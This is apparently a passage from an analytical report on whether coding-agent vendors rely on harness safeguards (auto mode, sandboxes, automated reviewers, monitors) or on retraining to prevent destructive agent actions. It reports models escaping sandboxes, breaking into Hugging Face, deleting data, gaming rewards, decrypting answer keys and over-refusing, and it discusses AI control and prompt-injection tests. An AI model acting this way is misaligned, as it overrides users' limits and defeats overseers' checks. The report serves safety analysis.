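Anthropic advertises auto mode as safer than manual approval and as a way to get more work done. It says users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Both announcements name customers. An Adobe team uses auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests the next morning.

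The 25% figure is weak evidence about productivity. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been the most enthusiastic users. A tally of pull requests also counts a corrected typo the same as a new payment system, and somebody still has to review the extra ones. The ninefold figure is even weaker evidence about output, because removing most of the prompts will lengthen the time between them whether or not the work is good.

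More work also means more chances to delete something. If 25% more pull requests meant 25% more commands, the share of destructive commands that slip through would have to fall by a fifth to keep the expected loss the same. Auto mode easily exceeded that reduction when compared with human testers, who were shown only obvious dangers. The tests with ambiguous requests had no human comparison, so they can't show whether auto mode achieves the same reduction there.

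OpenAI gives similar reasons for Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask permission for a trivial web request. They also argue that users frustrated by permission prompts switch to full-access mode, so removing prompts can make people safer. Users' settings support that argument, though it also suits a company that wants its agents to work longer.

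Replit made autonomy a larger part of its product after the deletion. Two months later, in September 2025, it introduced Agent 3, which it designed to work more independently, according to Built In's *Replit Secures $250M to Scale AI Software Platform* (2025). In November 2026, it launched Missions, in which a large group of agents pursues a goal within a budget and boundaries that the customer sets (Replit, 2026). In Replit's own test, the agents had a $3,000 budget and took two days to build and test a system for monitoring applications. Customers would have little reason to buy such a product if they had to approve every command.

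This explanation predicts well which harness fixes vendors would choose. Separate databases, sandboxes, checkpoints and automated reviewers all let the agent keep working, and vendors are moving away from the approval prompt, which stops it. But the explanation gives no reason to expect vendors to prefer harness fixes to retraining, since a more careful model also needs less supervision. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6's training as a way to improve autonomy.

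Some fixes went against commercial incentives. Planning-only modes make the agent wait, and Claude Code's prompt for catastrophic removals interrupts even users who asked not to be interrupted. Neither hurts vendors much, because users choose planning-only modes and rarely see the removal prompt. Codex's default sandbox is a more serious exception, because OpenAI shipped it before there was a reviewer to answer the approval prompts it caused.

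The customers featured in Anthropic's advertising also want limits. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand.

A vendor also may not earn more when an agent runs longer. Replit now charges by effort, from about $0.06 for a simple run to several dollars for a complex one, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. But Replit has to pay for the models, and its gross margin in 2025 moved between 36% and minus 14%. At the lower figure, it spent $1.14 for each dollar of sales before staff and marketing costs, so a longer run would have deepened the loss.

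Anthropic's subscribers pay a fixed fee, and in August Anthropic stopped charging most of them for the extra tokens the classifier uses. The company presumably expects to earn the money back by keeping customers and selling larger plans.

### Defaults for different customers

Anthropic didn't switch everyone to auto mode at once.

| Claude Code customers | Default announced in August 2026 | Charge for the classifier |
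|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default | Dropped on August 7 |
| Enterprise plan | Auto mode only if the customer turns it on | To be dropped when the default changes |
| Claude API and cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Auto mode only if the customer turns it on | To be dropped when the default changes |

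Anthropic said the delay would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend the default to the remaining customers within about a month. In an October 22 update, it promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organizations.

Anthropic left its largest customers on the old default, which it probably would not have done if it cared only about getting agents to run longer. But the delay is only modest evidence of restraint, because Anthropic always meant to move them. It also has a commercial reason to ask first, since large companies often have security staff who would object to an unannounced change.

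Auto mode may be most valuable to these customers. According to Vorwerck, Nuro's engineers hated approving commands one at a time, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped it when auto mode came out. Because a company like this forbids full access, Anthropic could sell unattended work there only once auto mode provided a reviewer the security team could accept.

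### Blame

A vendor that wanted to avoid blame would make its safeguards optional and, after a loss, point to the ones the user had turned off. Thibault Sottiaux did point out in July 2026 that most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened in full-access mode. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and tells users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. It also published customer stories, collected by Vorwerck, in which Kunsman says of a cloud engineer's work that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

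An honest vendor would make the same statements, because users can't protect themselves unless they know that full-access mode was involved in the deletions.

Terms of service only weakly support this explanation. Software companies commonly disclaim liability for lost data, and the disclaimer normally applies whether the user's safeguards were on or off, so an optional sandbox adds little legal protection for the vendor. A user's settings might matter more under a contract that a large customer has negotiated. With other customers, an optional sandbox would mainly give the vendor an argument to use in public.

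Replit could have made such an argument after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, since critics were already faulting Lemkin. But Amjad Masad called the deletion unacceptable, in a post that Fortune quotes, instead of blaming the customer. Replit's main fix, separate databases for new apps, also didn't rely on careless users to turn on a setting. OpenAI took the same line about users who had turned the protections off, and then changed the product for them.

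The decline of approval prompts is stronger evidence against the blame explanation, because a company mainly worried about blame would have kept them. An approval prompt is nearly ideal for shifting blame, since it leaves a record of the user agreeing to the command. When auto mode approves a command, Anthropic's model makes the decision, and the user may never see the command.

Vendors offer full-access modes simply because users want them. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass permissions mode. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. If Anthropic removed bypass mode, many of these people would probably write broader permission rules or move to another agent. Kunsman told Vorwerck that auto mode was a better choice than bypassing permissions and far faster than answering prompts,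 so a good alternative may draw users away from full access without a ban.

User demand for full-access modes doesn't excuse leaving out backups. People turn on full access to avoid prompts and restrictions, and hardly anyone wants to lose the chance to recover their files. A vendor could copy the user's files before each risky command without prompting them. Vendors mostly don't, and the effort and storage involved explain this better than a plan to blame the user does.

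### What a deletion costs the vendor

The customer bears most of the damage from a deletion. Suppose an agent destroys $10,000 of data belonging to someone on Replit's $20-a-month Core plan, and the customer leaves for a year. Replit loses $240 in sales. At 36%, its best gross margin in 2025, that is about $86 in gross profit, less than 1% of the damage. Replit would lose as much as the customer did only if about 115 more subscribers left for a year because they heard about the deletion.

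Replit received a lot of bad publicity in July 2025, so its revenue afterwards is a fair place to look for such losses. The figures below are Asplund's estimates of *annual recurring revenue*, the yearly value of current subscriptions and similar income, from *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*.

| Date | Estimated annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $16 million |
| June 2025 | $70 million |
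| July 2025 | $106 million |
| October 2025 | $253 million |

Replit's revenue grew by about 31% a month from the end of 2024 to July 2025, and by about 34% a month from July to October. These estimates are rough, and the July figure may be from before or after the deletion, but they show no sign of a slump. Replit (2025) reported annualized revenue of $150 million on September 10, when investors valued the company at $3 billion, almost three times its 2023 value. Investors put in another $400 million in March 2026, according to Sacra.

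The deletion may still have hurt Replit's business. Fast growth can hide many departures, and the company might have grown faster without the bad press. The quick fixes may also have kept customers who would otherwise have left. SFist reported that Lemkin stayed.

Business customers could give Replit a stronger reason to act than the subscribers it might lose. By October 2025, people at companies such as Coinbase, Zillow and Mercedes-Benz were using Replit to build internal tools and prototypes, according to Asplund. SaaStr considered the old shared database too insecure for any serious commercial application, so Replit would have needed to replace it to win such customers even if Lemkin had never lost any records. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit had also been advertising itself as "the safest place for vibe coding," which was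 hard to keep claiming while an agent could erase live data.

Vendors also run these agents on their own systems, where they bear the whole loss. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of the chips running training jobs. Auto mode, the default for Anthropic's staff, flagged the commands before they ran. The company therefore has good reason to want a reviewer that works, whatever its customers do.

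Competition also gives vendors a reason to improve the model. Anthropic commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran the test, trying 72 attacks ten times each on several models.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with an automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded in full-access mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
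| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, but the last column suggests that most of Claude's advantage came from the model. Even without a reviewer, the Claude models resisted far more attacks than Sol did with one. The test used an outside browser tool, so it left out some of both companies' usual defenses, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results appeared. It also measured resistance to attacks, not accidental deletions. Still, a vendor that can advertise numbers like these has a commercial reason to pay for the training behind them.

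### The engineering case for the harness

Much of this behavior can be explained without commercial incentives. A developer with no customers or shareholders would probably also fix the harness first.

A vendor that wanted to stop its agent from deleting production records could take away the agent's permission to write to the production database and check the result with a handful of commands. It could also retrain the model. But showing that the retrained model proposes such a deletion less than once in 100,000 commands would take about 300,000 test commands without a failure, and the vendor would have to repeat the test for the next model.

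A harness change is also easier to undo. If a new permission check blocks too much, the vendor can remove it the same day, and the model will write code as well as before. Retraining can change many behaviors at once, and returning to the old weights would remove the improvements as well as the mistake.

So we can't infer much about vendors' motives from the fact that they started with the harness. A fix that engineers recommend but that makes the product less pleasant to use would be better evidence, and Claude Code's sandbox is a good candidate. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for unattended work, but Claude Code's own is inconvenient and off by default. Anthropic did turn on auto mode, which interrupts people much less, so it seems to have preferred autonomy.

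OpenAI faced much the same commercial pressure, since both companies sell coding agents to programmers who dislike interruptions. It left Codex's sandbox on anyway, so the pressure evidently doesn't determine the choice.

Vendors had a commercial incentive to offer checkpoints, because they hardly interrupt the agent and users would welcome a dependable undo button. Yet Claude Code's checkpoints still have gaps and OpenAI withdrew Codex's `/undo` command, apparently because a reliable undo is hard to build.

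## Whether a tighter harness reduces the need to change the model

Fixing the harness first may delay retraining by giving vendors less reason to do it. If Codex stops every attempt to delete a home directory, users keep their files and have nothing to complain about, even if the model proposes the deletion as often as before. But each blocked attempt also gives OpenAI a recorded mistake to train against, so a better harness could instead help the company improve the model.

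### Fewer accidents and fewer warnings

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that safeguards can remove the warnings that would push people to fix the underlying problem. Kulveit was worried about an AI takeover, not lost files, and was writing about *AI control*, the practice of preventing a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad. If control measures stop a fairly weak system from causing visible damage, the public has less reason to demand better models. Kulveit expected companies to describe the incidents they stopped vaguely, as proof that their safety systems had worked.

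In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit compares these measures to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

One commenter replied that a company that looks for bad behavior should find more evidence of it, and that it would be surprising if not looking worked better. Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team may learn of a blocked attempt that the public never hears about, and in aviation, governments didn't act on problems that experts already knew about until people died.

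Applying this argument to deleted files is this report's own extension, and OpenAI's record partly supports both sides. OpenAI added reinforcement learning against the `$HOME` error after users had publicly reported losing files. If a check in Codex had caught the commands that deleted them, the training might have come later or not at all. But OpenAI had already been training its models against destructive actions for eight months.

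In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about an unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in limited internal use, the model often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub.

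OpenAI paused access to the model and improved its training and safeguards. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model's commands had frozen and it tried to kill every process it could on the machine, but the attempt timed out.

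In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected that the safeguards worked mostly by catching attempts, "not by removing the motivation to try." On this view, a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest symptom.

That is a fair criticism of the replay, since OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught but not how often the model tried to overstep its limits. OpenAI also changed the model. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and it says that training them to remember better kept the model within its limits for longer. Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting was the main problem.

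### Where the harness is missing

Blocking a call in the harness does not change the model's weights. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a harness that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested it with five of Alibaba's Qwen models. At least 33 forbidden calls ran without the checks, and none ran with them. Explaining each denial to the model also reduced repeated attempts. But the same models would presumably make forbidden calls again if run without the harness.

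A fix for one product can also fail in another. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of one of Anthropic's system cards, discusses a model that took risky actions without permission and too readily picked up login tokens. Anthropic responded by changing the prompt in Claude Code. According to the critique, this didn't work when the model operated a graphical interface, and Anthropic hadn't investigated what in training caused the behavior.

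Users also turn protections off, as in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started with permissions bypassed. Suppose a model proposes 100 destructive commands, 25 of them in unprotected sessions, and the harness stops 90% of the other 75. This example was made up for this reference, as were all its numbers except the one-quarter share.

| Change | Get through in protected sessions | Get through in unprotected sessions | Total |
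|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| The harness stops 99% instead of 90% | 0.8 | 25 | 25.8 |
| Retraining halves the number proposed | 3.8 | 12.5 | 16.3 |

Cutting the harness's misses by 90% helps only modestly in this example, because most of the damage happens when the harness is off. Even a perfect harness would leave 25 commands, more than retraining leaves. The example probably overstates the danger, since some people who bypass permissions do so inside a container, as Anthropic recommends.

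### Blocked commands as training data

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how failures in use led to changes in a model. It turned the long-running model's misbehavior into new tests, and found that doing better on those tests made the model safer in use. It also argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company has to learn partly from limited, monitored use. Safeguards make the risk of this acceptable by reducing the damage from each new mistake.

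Anthropic plans to add more real cases to its test of 52 overeager actions. It describes using them to improve auto mode's classifier but doesn't say whether it trains Claude on them.

Other developers turn failures into written instructions. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learned rules from 642 recorded runs in which coding agents had misbehaved. The rules made agents substantially more reliable. Their main drawback was that agents then refused too much.

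*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses during ordinary use into rewards, updates Composer's weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. The paper doesn't discuss deletions, but two of the mistakes it describes would matter to anyone training on blocked commands.

At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A vendor that dropped blocked commands from its training data might create the same loophole, since the model would not be penalized for proposing them.

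Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. A model penalized for every blocked command could easily learn to put off work in the same way.

Most blocked commands may also be harmless, which would make them poor examples of what to avoid. At Gusto, the classifier has blocked at least one tool call in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a false alarm. At the hypothetical rate of destructive commands used earlier, only about one block in 500 would stop a destructive command. A vendor would have to separate those from the false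 alarms before training on them.

Another limit of training on blocked commands, also this reference's own argument, is that it can leave just as many destructive commands getting past the reviewer. Suppose a model proposes 100 destructive commands and a reviewer catches 83, in line with Anthropic's test. The vendor trains on those 83, which removes 90% of commands of that kind but none of the kind the reviewer misses. The model now proposes about 25 destructive commands, but 17 still get past the reviewer, as before, so the training helps only people who work without the reviewer.

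The training might also reduce the mistakes that the reviewer misses, but OpenAI's results on undoing long sessions show that such improvements don't always carry over. To help users who already have a reviewer, a vendor also needs examples from other sources, such as users' reports of lost files.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, supports using both kinds of fix but not relying on control. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike writes that having a more trusted model monitor a less trusted one takes few resources and has "basically no downside." But it is hard to know how much safety this adds, because testers may not discover how well a model could evade the monitor. Leike therefore wants companies to build models they can trust instead of depending on control. Kulveit would presumably dispute that monitoring has no downside.

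### Fewer mistakes but more unexpected routes

In 2026, Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down." Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. One worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

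A more capable model should make errors like the `$HOME` one less often, because that was a mistake about a path. It wouldn't necessarily make fewer deletions like GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Sol couldn't find the virtual machines it had permission to delete, it chose three others, and greater skill alone wouldn't have made it stop and ask. Training can reduce this tendency to go ahead without permission, as GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of working around barriers suggests.

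Fewer mistakes also don't guarantee a lower total risk. Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 4.8 as very low but higher than that of models before Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

Rules that match the text of a command are likely to lose the most effectiveness as models improve, because a more capable model can find more ways to get the same result. Anthropic expects that users will also have more trouble noticing when an agent has gone off track as its commands become more ambitious.

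An automated reviewer can improve along with the agent. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user intended. In tests by Yang and colleagues, however, a stronger reviewer helped little with ambiguous requests. A reviewer that considers one action at a time can also approve a series of harmless-looking steps that together do damage. For the long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

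A sandbox doesn't require anyone to predict the command, so it should be more reliable, but a capable agent may find a flaw in it. Anthropic found that the widely used components of its sandboxes held but a network proxy it had built itself failed, and it advises others to be wary of custom parts. It also recommends limiting what the agent can reach before working on the model's behavior, because protection that depends on the model will "never be 100% effective."

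Backups should be affected least, though no source cited here makes this argument. A copy of the photographs in `uploads` is just as useful however the agent deleted the originals, as long as the agent can't reach the copy. None of these harness fixes makes the model less inclined to look for a way around a limit; that takes retraining or better instructions.

### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face break-in

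OpenAI's agents had looked for such a workaround in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 26 the company published a plan with changes to both the software around its models and the way it trains them. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the break-in. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

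| Part of the plan | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Run risky code in virtual machines, isolate networks at two separate layers and keep testing the boundaries | Models can find unknown flaws, so no single control is enough |
| Monitoring | Monitor the written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |
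| Pretraining | Add material on destructive actions and unauthorized access, and filter synthetic data more strictly | Models need a stronger foundation for safe behavior |
| Reinforcement learning | Discourage unsafe behavior in more kinds of training, and set thresholds for intervening in a run | Training had rewarded some out-of-bounds shortcuts |
| Alignment evaluation | Test models throughout development, including those never meant for release | An internal prototype was responsible for most of the activity |

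OpenAI is most specific about why it is changing reinforcement learning. It reviewed past training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting the systems around them, and that probing of those systems became more common during one run. The agents also rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

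OpenAI also found good evidence that the harness helps. In a test it built afterwards, running the models with the harness and instructions that customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

OpenAI still has reasons to retrain its models despite the hundredfold reduction. The evaluation had run without those protections, partly because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI needs its models to behave better in its own research, where some safeguards have to be off. It also says that future incidents may look different, so it wants training that works against kinds of misbehavior it hasn't seen.

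The plan fits Kulveit's view that visible harm prompts action, since it went much further than OpenAI's response to the long-running model. But the public break-in wasn't the only cause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable. According to the technical report, many of the alignment methods were in development well before July.

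Monitoring and retraining can still compete for staff and computing power. Kulveit expected control work to take some resources from alignment but did not consider this the main danger. OpenAI increased both after the break-in. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.
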